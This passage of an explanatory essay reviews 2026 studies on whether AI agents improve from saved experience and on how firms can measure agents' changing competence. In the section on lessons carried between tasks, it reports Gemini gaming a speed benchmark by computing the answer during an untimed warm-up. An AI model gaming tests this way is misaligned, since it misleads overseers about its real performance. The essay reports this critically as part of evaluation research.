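| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| A notepad that the agent updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
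| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| ACE, which edits a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| A notepad that the agent updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Of the 12 systems tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in context gained the most, and ACE cost the most. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain context for the same money, though its scores were lower on average. The other two memory systems gained less than half as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, which is a little too broad given Mem0's result.

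The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The published totals for the top system imply the following gains.

| Series | What an agent could discover | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts for three furniture stores (12 years) | How demand grows for each kind of product and store | 71% |
| Questions about a database (40) | Where the data is and how it is coded | 25% |
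| Radio scans (90) | Which channels transmitters use, including silent ones | 24% |
| Bug fixes in two code repositories (19) | Where the main code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease (20 studies) | Which traits predict survival across studies | 7% |
| Poker (120 hands) | The habits of three kinds of opponent | 3% |

Without the sales series, the average would be 16%. In that series, the agent gets only the past year's figures from one store but has to forecast sales at all three. An agent with access to its history also has figures from the other stores, so much of its advantage may come from having more data rather than from becoming a better forecaster.

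Gains were smallest where the agent had to draw a general conclusion from scattered evidence. In one of the disease studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. It decided that 28 belonged to some other study and gave them all the same estimate, although it had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies. The bookkeeper's correction about freight is easier to learn from, because she has already drawn the conclusion and the agent only has to remember and apply it.

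Experience also sometimes made agents perform worse. With the notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the best sales forecasts of any system, but its poker winnings were almost two-thirds lower than when it played every hand without notes. Another agent overreacted to small changes in its score. After scoring 0.945 on a sales forecast, it decided that its prediction for bed frame sales in New York was too high, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. After its score fell to 0.936, it predicted growth of 16% a year for the same product.

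ACE's results suggest that the best form for a lesson depends on the task. ACE gained almost nothing on the radio scans, where the agent needs an up-to-date list of channels, but it scored higher than any other system on the bug fixes, where general advice about how to work probably helps more.

These figures are less certain than they look because the researchers ran most agents with history five times but ran each comparison from a fresh start only once. With GPT-5.4, the fresh-start totals for the bug fixes ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the memory system, even though nothing carried over from one problem to the next. That spread is larger than most of GPT-5.4's measured gains on this task, though differences in the systems' instructions may account for some of it. The models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may learn more.

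### New games and stronger opponents

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) studied what agents can build for themselves over many rounds of practice. They scored the agents on *held-out* games, whose moves and results the agents could not learn from.

The model's weights stay fixed, and every game starts with an empty context window. Only a collection of programs, strategies and notes passes from one game to the next. The harder of two chess settings has 20 rounds of revision. In each round, the agent plays 16 practice games against the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers had weakened. A stronger version of Stockfish rates each of the agent's moves, and the model then studies the games and revises its collection. To measure progress, the agent also plays 12 held-out games against opponents about as strong as those in practice and 12 against a stronger one.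 A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and the score is the percentage of available points.

The researchers define *plasticity* as the improvement in the held-out score divided by the cost of learning:

*P* = (*S*ₜ − *S*₀) / *C*ₜ

Plasticity is (*S*ₜ − *S*₀) / *C*ₜ, where *S*₀ is the score before any learning, *S*ₜ is the score after *t* rounds, and *C*ₜ is the total spent on practice games and revisions, including revisions that failed the harness's checks. If an agent's score rises from 30% to 50% for $400, its plasticity is 50 points per $1,000. If another $400 brings no improvement, its plasticity drops to 25 points per $1,000, so the result depends on when the researchers end the experiment.

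To reduce this problem, they fit a smooth curve to the scores, *S*₀ + *A* × *C*^*h* / (*C*^*h* + *c*^*h*), where *S*₀ is the curve's starting score, *A* is its total rise, *C* is the cost so far, *c* is the cost at which the curve has risen halfway, and *h* sets its shape. They then calculate plasticity up to the first round at which the curve has made 90% of its rise. If the total rise is under 10 points, they record a plasticity of zero.

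| Model | Score in hard chess before learning | Average over the last five rounds | Plasticity on board games, in points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0% | 36.9% | 298 |

The last column combines chess with Go and Hex on small boards. All three models improved by roughly 36 to 41 points in hard chess, though each starting score comes from only 12 games. Their learning costs differed far more. At the average rates in the table, improving by 30 points would cost about $100 with Sol and $530 with Fable 5. Fable 5 was still the best player at the end, so the model with the lowest learning cost isn't always the best choice.

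Not every model learned. GPT-5.6 Luna did not reliably improve at the board games, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved at Hex but got worse at Go.

Sol's advantage disappeared in NetHack, a long game in which the player explores a dungeon and sees only part of it at a time. Over 40 rounds, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420. Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 5,800, the only reliable improvement among the six models. Each model played one series of rounds, with ten new games per round, so Sol's decline may be partly chance. But a buyer who had seen only the board-game results would have expected Sol to improve quickly.

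Agents generally improved less, or less consistently, against stronger opponents. In Go, Fable 5's score rose from 20% to 80% against opponents like those in practice, and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. Sol was an exception in Hex, where it improved by 50 points against the stronger opponent and 37.5 against the familiar ones. The stronger opponents still played the same game the agent had practiced, and the researchers didn't test whether tools from chess would help an agent learn Go.

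### Practice or extra computing

In chess, the agents put much of what they learned into chess programs. Sol began by choosing every move itself, and in one early game it gave away a pawn and then a knight. After the first round, it wrote a program that looks ahead, and by round 18 that program was choosing every move in a game that Sol won. Fable 5 also wrote a program and improved it after particular mistakes. For example, after one that left its king under attack, it added a search for ways out of check.

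A capable model could write a chess program without having lost a game. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the benefit of the agents' experience from that of the extra computing used to analyse games and revise tools. They suggest giving some agents the same budget for revision but no feedback. If those agents improved as much, the chess results would mostly show that agents benefit from time to build tools, which a vendor could provide before release.

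Some of the improvement clearly depended on experience. In a practice game, Sol made an opening move that Stockfish rated a mistake, and afterwards it added the position and the move to a list of moves to avoid. Two rounds later, the same position came up in a held-out game, and Sol's program chose a different move. When the researchers removed the entry, the program made the old mistake again. This is good evidence that the entry worked, but it helps only when exactly the same position comes up.

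### Saved tools that agents don't use

Agents often ignored what they had saved. The researchers had an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether a saved program or note was relevant to each move and whether the logs showed the agent using it. Nearly all chess moves had a relevant program or note available. Luna used none on about 98% of those moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 87%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 51% and GPT-5.5 on 28%. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was 2% to 6%.

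Those last four still ended with very different scores, so using saved tools isn't enough. Between 83% and 99% of their remaining mistakes happened while a relevant tool was in use. GPT-5.5, for example, kept adding rules against an early capture that loses a knight, but its program took the move from a list of prepared openings before reaching those rules. It was still making the mistake in the last round.

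Luna's notes made it play worse. Luna could make only a limited number of calls to the model in each game, and it had been losing games by running out. By the last round, its notes included an instruction to save calls by playing the first move on the list of legal moves. In one game it did this on every turn, so it lost a knight and then allowed checkmate.

An agent can also stop using something that works. In hard chess, GPT-5.5 used its saved tools on nearly every relevant move from round 2 to round 8, but on half or fewer from round 9 onwards, though the tools hadn't changed. If the accounts agent stopped using the freight note, the bookkeeper would find the freight missing from the accounts even though the note in the folder was correct and complete.

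### Losing experience halfway through a task

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) took away agents' earlier experience. For each task, agents had between two and twelve hours to improve a piece of software or a machine-learning model, for example by making a sorting program faster. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

Near the middle of a run, the researchers continued the work in two ways. One agent carried on as before. The other started again from the same half-finished solution, but without the earlier conversation, its notes or the comments in the code. The researchers compared only the next version each agent saved, because the restarted agent might rediscover what it had lost if it kept working.

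Erasing its experience hurt LongCat-2.0 the most, lowering its average score over 32 tasks by 0.145. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored considerably lower. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, dropped by only 0.036, perhaps because it can find a good approach without much trial and error. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 higher without its experience, but this was due to a few unfinished versions that scored zero. It did worse without its experience on 17 tasks and better on 10.

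The restarted Opus agent still had the half-finished solution, which contains much of what Opus had learned in the first half of the run, just as the corrected March ledger contains the freight rule. The small loss therefore doesn't mean that Opus had learned little.

Individual runs show that experience can help an agent or mislead it. On the sorting task, GPT-5.5 had already found that one method was slow and moved on, but the copy without that experience tried it again. On a different task, DeepSeek had tried a strong algorithm once, measured it as slow and given up on it. The copy without that experience tried the algorithm again, got it working properly and overtook the original.

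### Lessons carried to a different task

That experiment measures learning within a task. In a second experiment, each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on each of four tasks, then used the relevant file on 19 new tasks. The researchers compared the results of running each new task three times with the lessons and three times without them.

With lessons from another task, DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.093, GPT-5.5's by 0.063 and GLM-5.2's by 0.040. Opus 4.7's hardly changed, and Gemini's fell by 0.017. LongCat's average also fell, although its performance had dropped the most when its own history was removed. A model can evidently rely heavily on experience within one task and still be bad at turning it into advice for the next.

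DeepSeek had the lowest scores without lessons, so it had the most room to improve. Its lessons were mostly about working carefully by checking the constraints, verifying the result, and going back to the last good version if something breaks. Thirteen of its 57 runs scored zero without these lessons, and none did with them. Opus, by contrast, had learned to speed up a program by storing answers for reuse. It spent six rounds applying this to a task in which inputs rarely repeated, so looking up stored answers only added work.

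Gemini carried over a way to cheat. On a task that measured how fast a program could compute a cryptographic code, it computed the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored answer once timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, which would look like successful learning to anyone who saw only the scores, but the calculation was no faster.

### Full histories and written lessons

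Two of the studies appear to disagree about what an agent should keep. In the study by Asawa and colleagues, the best system kept its whole history. Li, Yang and colleagues found that short written lessons worked better than access to all the files from the earlier task for all three models they tested.

The difference probably lies in how similar the next task is. When the next question concerns the same database, small details such as a column's name are exactly what the agent needs. When the next task is a different program, most details of the old one are clutter, and a general rule such as "check the result before saving" is more useful. The accounts agent should therefore keep plenty of detail for April's accounts at the same firm, but if the vendor wanted it to help another firm, a few general lessons would be better. (The two experiments aren't exact opposites, since a folder of old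 files is harder to use than a conversation already in the context window.)

Similarity between tasks also affects what a test can find. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that run tasks one after another without analysing how one could help with the next. If an agent gains nothing from such a test, it may be bad at learning, or the earlier tasks may not have contained anything useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* instead uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and reasoning. *ContinualSkillBench* uses 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, ordered by difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but the gain varied greatly between models and fields.

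The studies also differ on which models seem to benefit. Li, Yang and colleagues found that weaker models often gained more from experience, but in chess several of the weaker models hardly improved. One likely reason is that the chess agents had to decide what to build, build it, and remember to use it. In the experiment with lessons, the researchers gave the agent a file and told it to consult the file. A weak model may benefit from good notes even if it would never have opened them unprompted.

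### Forgetting and cost

None of the three studies tests forgetting thoroughly. The poker series is designed to, because two kinds of opponent leave and later return, but most agents gained so little from earlier hands that they had little to forget. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into its gain on the first problem after a change and its gain on later problems. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on the first problem, so they mostly had to learn each new situation afresh. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most but adapted less well to new information. This split is rough because few problems come right after a change (only one of the 40 questions in the database series does).

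The agents in the chess and Go experiments had fixed weights, so they couldn't forget through retraining, but they could still lose ability. Opus 5 improved substantially in Go, but its score dropped sharply after it made an error while revising its tools in the last round.

Spending more on memory didn't reliably lead to more learning. Gemini 3 Flash with plain context had a normalised gain of 16.4% for under $8, almost twice ACE's gain for about an eighth of the cost. Among the four models with a measurable plasticity on the board games, the cheapest learner gained about 20 times as much per dollar as the most expensive. But plasticity doesn't include the cost of using what the agent has learned, and a firm may have to pay that cost every month.

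### What the results mean for the four views

The success of plain context supports Amodei's case for in-context learning. It is also evidence that agents need experience, because the same models did much worse on most of these series when they started each problem afresh. The chess results give some support to Amodei's emphasis on training, because all the agents had the same opportunity to save tools, but whether they built good ones and used them depended largely on the model.

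The evidence for saved notes and tools is mixed. Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sol improved greatly using only saved files, though the doubt about extra computing remains. But ACE did badly in Asawa and colleagues' test, and the poker notes did real harm. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that one model's lessons don't always help another. GLM's lessons didn't help LongCat, and GLM lost its improvement when it used LongCat's lessons instead of its own. This weakens the claim that a firm can change models and keep its notes, at least for advice about how to work. Plain facts, such as when the freight bill arrives, should transfer more easily.

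None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so they can't show whether doing so would work better. The top system achieved only a quarter of the available improvement. Updating weights would be most worth trying on poker and the disease studies, where that system did worst and where an agent has to turn many observations into a general understanding. Patel expects training to help with this, and a version of the benchmark that included weight updates could test his claim.

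People who want limits on how agents change can cite the poker notes, Gemini's cheating and Opus 5's faulty tool. Freezing the agents would have prevented all three, but also Fable 5's improvement. A less restrictive remedy is to test each revision before the agent starts using it. In the chess and Go experiments, the harness checked that new tools were valid and would run, but not that they improved the agent's play. A few practice games with the old and new tools would probably have been enough to reject Opus 5's last revision.

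## Measuring competence that changes during deployment

A few practice games can expose a bad revision because chess games are quick and the rules never change. The import firm can't test a revision that quickly, and while it waits for results, the agent, the work and the people around it all change. If the accounts agent did 80% of its jobs correctly in January and 85% in June, the firm can't conclude that the agent learned anything, or even got better.

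### Which agent a score describes

Suppose the vendor tests the agent in January and reports a success rate of 80%. By June the vendor has replaced the model and revised the harness twice, and the agent has saved 60 notes. The January score therefore doesn't measure the agent now in use.

One remedy is to record the versions of the model and harness with every result, along with a copy of the agent's artifacts. But an agent that saves a note after every task is slightly different each time, so each exact version has only one result. To get enough results, the firm has to group versions together, for instance by ignoring differences in the notes, but then it can't use those results to find out whether the notes matter.

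A model upgrade is easy to mistake for learning. For example, the vendor might test four combinations on the same tasks and get these success rates.

| | Without saved notes | With saved notes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 72% |
| New model | 75% | 78% |

The firm started with the old model and no notes, and now has the new model with notes. Its records would show a rise of 18 points, only part of which comes from experience. The notes add 12 points to the old model but only 3 to the new one, which can work out most of what they contain. The firm needs the old model to fill in the whole table, and vendors retire old models. But the bottom row is enough to find the current gain from experience, and the firm can produce that row at any time by running today's agent with and without its notes.

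### Tests that teach the agent

A test can change the agent it measures. If the vendor gives the accounts agent an invented firm's ledger and then shows it the correct profit, the agent may save a lesson from the exercise and do better on the next test without having learned anything from its job. It may also carry the invented firm's billing dates into the real accounts.

Testers can avoid this by copying the agent, making the copy's weights and artifacts read-only, and running it in a separate workspace. During a long task, the copy may need notes from Monday to continue on Tuesday, so it needs temporary storage, which the testers delete after the test. Testing this copy shows what the agent can do now, but not how quickly it learns. To measure that, the testers have to let a second copy learn from some tasks and then test it on others.

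Copying doesn't stop the developer from learning from the test. If the developer reads the failures and rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent them, the test results have still influenced the agent. The developer then needs new tasks to find out whether the change helps more generally.

The order of tasks also affects the results. An agent that starts with a simple month may learn a rule that helps with a complicated one. If it starts with the complicated month, it may save a muddled rule and apply it to everything. An early mistake can also stay in the files if the workspace doesn't reset between tasks. An agent that learned nothing will appear to improve if the last few tasks in a test happen to be easy.

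Testers can give several copies the same tasks in different orders. With ten tasks and ten copies, they can arrange for each task to appear exactly once in each position, so that no position has easier tasks than another. This takes 100 runs instead of ten, and it works only for tasks that could come in any order. A copy can't sensibly do April's accounts before March's, for example, because April's start from March's closing balances.

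### Users who learn and judges who can't see

People get better at using agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026), OpenAI found that people used its products about 50% more per day six months after opening an account than in their first month, and tried twice as many different tasks. These figures measure use rather than skill, but some of those people have presumably learned what to ask for and how to ask for it. If the finance director starts attaching a list of recent deliveries to his request, the agent will make fewer mistakes with the freight even if the agent hasn't changed.

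The firm could save the director's early requests and give them, word for word, to the current agent. It could also ask a new employee to work with the experienced agent and the director to work with a fresh one. A large company can run this swap with hundreds of people, but in a small firm, one director and one new employee will differ in too many other ways for a reliable comparison. Some of the improvement may also come from the director and the agent adapting to each other, because the agent has learned what the director means by "the usual report" and the director has learned that the agent will understand the phrase.

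Measuring competence also requires judging which tasks succeeded. The easiest judge to use is the agent or another copy of its model, and companies rely on such ratings. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an Anthropic index in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The index relies partly on ratings by Claude. If a new version of the model rates work more generously, the index will rise even if the work is no better.

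Outside experts are better judges but expensive. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from a Princeton-based project, describes a "shadow evaluation". The project team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

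The agents had reviewed their own work along the way and identified many of the problems that the experts later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A self-assessment can therefore be fairly accurate without leading to better work. Expert review has its own bias, since the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. It is also slow; for example, the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of two runs.

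Some firms may prefer to count how often people step in. If a bookkeeper corrected an agent ten times in January and twice in June, the agent may need less help, or she may have stopped checking its work. The log would look the same either way. The firm could have her check a few randomly chosen jobs in full, however well the agent seems to be doing, and count the errors found months later. Random checks take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

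Success rates also depend on whether they include work that people helped with. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on tasks of that length by more than half.

### When the work changes

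As people come to trust an agent, they give it harder work, so its overall success rate can fall even while it improves at every kind of task. The table shows an imaginary agent that does 100 tasks in each of two months.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 80 tasks, 90% correct | 20 tasks, 40% correct | 80% |
| Month 6 | 40 tasks, 95% correct | 60 tasks, 55% correct | 71% |

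In the first month, the agent gets 72 easy tasks and 8 hard ones right, 80 in total. In the sixth month, it gets 38 easy tasks and 33 hard ones right, 71 in total. A manager who saw only the totals would think the agent had got worse and might delete the notes that improved its performance.

The remedy is to calculate how the later agent would have done on the earlier work. On the first month's mix, its success rate would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%, 7 points higher than before. Public-health statisticians make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

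The size of the improvement depends on which mix the firm chooses. On the sixth month's mix, the earlier agent would have scored 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40%, or 60%, so the later agent is 11 points better. Both answers are correct, but the original mix is better for checking whether the original job is going better, and the sixth month's mix is better for planning next month's work.

This adjustment needs difficulty labels that mean the same thing over time. If "hard" meant a disputed invoice in January and a tax inspection in June, the 55% and the 40% measure different kinds of work. Someone who labels tasks after seeing the results may also call a task hard because the agent failed it. The firm should label each task before the agent starts, and occasionally have the same person relabel a sample of old tasks to check whether the standard has changed.

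A change in the mix of tasks can also raise an agent's total without any improvement in the agent, for example if its users learn to keep the hard tasks for themselves.

### Too few long tasks

Suppose the firm has dealt with all of this and wants to know whether a new set of notes has done harm. Specifically, it wants to detect a fall in success from 80% to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The number of tasks it needs in each period is roughly

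*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. For success rates of 80% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 tasks before the change and another 1,090 after it.

An agent that sorts 100 invoices a day sorts about 1,100 in 11 days. An agent that does 20 long tasks a month needs over four years to do that many for each measurement period. The accounts agent closes the books twelve times a year, so it would need about 91 years.

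With 20 tasks in each period, the firm could reliably detect a drop in success only if it fell from 80% to roughly 40%. With six months of results in each period, or 120 tasks, it could detect a fall to about 64%. Waiting longer makes the estimate more precise but less useful, because the agent keeps changing in the meantime. A four-year average would cover many models and thousands of notes, so it would not describe any of the agents that did the work.

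Longer tasks make this worse, because the same amount of work contains fewer of them. Buyers therefore get the least evidence about whether the agent is still good at long tasks, the ones that matter most to them.

#### Partial scores

The firm can get more information from each task by scoring its parts. The accounts might have ten separate checks, such as whether the opening balance is right and whether every payment has an invoice. But an agent that gets one check wrong is more likely to get the others wrong too, so ten checks give less information than ten independent ones would. If the correlation between any two checks is 0.5, ten of them carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent checks. To detect a five-point fall in the average check, the firm would need about 600 tasks in each period instead of 1,090, which is still two and a half years' work.

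An agent can also score well on a task's individual goals and still produce a useless result. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. Task size, measured by the text that passed to and from the tools when a scripted program did the task, ranged from about 64,000 tokens to about a million. In the finance environment, GPT-5.6 Sol met 93.7% of the individual goals in the smallest tasks and 85.8% in the largest, but the share of whole tasks it completed fell from 66.7% to zero.

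The opposite mistake is less likely, since an agent that meets few of the goals can't have finished the job. But even among runs that met at least 80% of their goals, whole-task success fell from 92.1% on the smallest tasks to 65.7% on the largest. A high partial score is therefore weaker evidence of whole-task success on larger tasks. In the March accounts, the agent could pass every check except the one on freight and still report the wrong profit.

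Partial scores are more useful for finding out why an agent fails. On the largest tasks, Liu and colleagues found that 54% of failed final answers came from agents that had stopped after meeting less than a quarter of the goals, with over half of their permitted tool calls left. A developer who knew only that the tasks had failed might have allowed more tool calls, which these agents wouldn't have used.

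#### Repeated fixed tasks

The firm could keep a set of old ledgers with known answers and run a read-only copy of the agent on them every month. This removes the effect of a changing mix, and the firm doesn't have to wait for new work to arrive. Running each ledger several times also reduces the effect of luck.

But repeated runs don't add variety. Running 20 ledgers 50 times each gives 1,000 results about the same 20 ledgers, and the agent may perform quite differently on others. METR (2026) estimates that even with its roughly 230 tasks, the choice of tasks often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or to 20. New long tasks are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at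 least $8,000.

Fixed tasks also go out of date, which may lower the score of an agent that keeps learning. Suppose the firm switches to a shipping company that bills on delivery, and the agent correctly replaces its freight note. The new note leads to the wrong profit on last year's ledger, so the agent's score falls because it has learned something true. The firm would have to give the agent last year's facts along with last year's ledger, or retire the task. If it retires too many tasks, it can no longer compare this year's scores with last year's. When METR revised its task collection in January, its horizon estimates changed even for models that had stayed the same.

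#### Paired comparisons

The most efficient remedy is to run the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and look only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the old version alone succeeds on 7.5% of tasks and the new version alone on 2.5%, while on the other 90% both succeed or both fail. The new version is again 5 points worse, but about 310 tasks, each run once by each version, are now enough to detect the difference. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed because the two versions agree so often, and it would not help if their results were unrelated.

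For work in progress, the firm can let only one of the two versions act. If both ask the bank for a missing statement, the second request will confuse the bank, and if both pay a supplier, the firm will pay twice. The other version has to work in a copy of the workspace, with simulated colleagues or recorded replies, and the recordings may not include an answer it needs. Comparing the two versions also shows only which is better. Both could be getting worse at the firm's real work if that work no longer resembles the test tasks.

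Even 310 tasks is more than a small firm will have. A vendor with many similar customers could pool their results with their permission, although the agents at different firms will have learned different things. The firm itself will usually learn more from reading the failures than from counting them. If the agent leaves out the freight two months in a row, the bookkeeper can see that it has a recurring problem without running a significance test.

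### OpenAI's record of its own research

Very large companies can get around the shortage of tasks. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents complete the work its own researchers give them. It estimated that from March to October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

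OpenAI had explained its basic method in September. A classifier model reads the records of agents' work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and looks for evidence of how it turned out. The September analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated version of the method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

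Leaving out uncertain cases can make the measured success rate very misleading. If the classifier couldn't settle 30 of 100 tasks and judged that 46% of the rest had succeeded, it counted 32 successes. The true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the other 30 succeeded. Those 30 probably aren't typical, because a researcher who throws away a poor result may leave no sign of it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that some work that looks finished contains mistakes that people have to fix. A classifier might miss some of those mistakes too.

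OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due only to improved ability. Sorting the tasks by length partly solves this problem, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

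A change in the mix of tasks could in principle produce nearly the whole rise. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers delegated only serving code in March, the overall success rate would be 25%. If monitoring made up 39% of the tasks by October and serving code made up the rest, the overall rate would be 46%.

That is an extreme case, and OpenAI's other evidence is mixed. Its September report found that the use of agents for monitoring, among other kinds of work, had grown notably since January, which would raise the success rate. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would probably lower it. The success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose even more steeply on longer ones, and changes in what researchers delegated seem unlikely to explain all of that. OpenAI could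 reduce the uncertainty by publishing monthly results for a fixed mix of work within each band of task length.

Even if the agents improved, the figures don't show that they learned from their work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cited changes in its models and harnesses as possible reasons for the rise in spending on agents. The same changes could have raised the success rate. Researchers also had seven months to learn how to use the agents. To measure how much experience helped, OpenAI would have to compare agents running the same model with and without what they had saved from earlier work.

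### Naam's case against the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. He begins with METR's four-hour 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. He then estimates newer models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. His rule of thumb is that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on the index, as it did among the models METR had tested.

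He then compares these estimates with how agents perform inside the companies. He estimates that agents can complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, even though he had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

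The slow growth matters more to his argument than the size of the gap. If real work and benchmarks both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind, and the forecasts would be early but otherwise sound. If real work improves more slowly, it will keep falling further behind.

Some of the gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is counted. METR's task lengths are based on skilled people who are new to a project, and in its small experiment such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for a researcher who knew the code, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges the difference and estimates it at up to tenfold, which at the upper end would leave a gap of about threefold. If the classifier estimated times for a newcomer,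 the difference would not explain any of the gap.

His choice of an 80% success rate also makes the result very sensitive to the share of requests that no agent could have completed. The imaginary agent from the explanation of METR's method has an 80% horizon that is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If 10% of requests fail whatever their length, its 80% horizon halves. If 15% fail, it drops to a quarter of what it was, and if 20% fail, it is zero. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and falls by less than a third when 15% of requests are impossible. Naam's correction for such requests therefore has to be accurate to within a few percentage points, and nobody has measured their share that accurately.

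The growth rate also depends on the threshold. OpenAI's figures give two points for each month, just enough to draw the kind of curve METR uses if we use the middle length of each band. The table shows what the curves imply.

| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

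The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation makes no correction for hopeless requests and extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks. Still, the bottom row supports his observation that the 80% horizon hardly grew. The top row, which stays close to the measured tasks, shows growth not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents got a great deal better at tasks they used to fail, and apparently not much more dependable on short ones. (Both rows would change if the mix of delegated work had changed, as OpenAI warned.)

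There is also no human score to compare with the agents'. METR's tasks come with full instructions, while a researcher's request to an agent may leave out important details. METR (2026) acknowledges that none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person, so its horizons don't show how an agent would do with the feedback a manager normally gives. OpenAI's headline figures count only work that needed no intervention, but a new colleague would often ask a question during a four-hour job without being thought to have failed. If people finished only 70% of such requests without further input from the requester, an agent's 46% should be judged against that 70% rather than against 100%.

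Zvi, who expects rapid progress, relies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The finding doesn't refute Naam, because models could be improving twice as fast on such tests while their success on researchers' ordinary requests grows slowly.

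Naam is right that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks is no reason to give an agent a week of ordinary research and expect it to finish. He also makes a stronger claim, that results on real work contradict the growth forecasts. This holds at 80% success but much less clearly at 50%, and it rests on a few months of data from a changing mix of tasks. OpenAI could test the claim by saving a random sample of each month's requests, with the files they refer to, and giving them to later agents. If October's agents did no better than March's on the short requests from March, Naam's claim would be much stronger.
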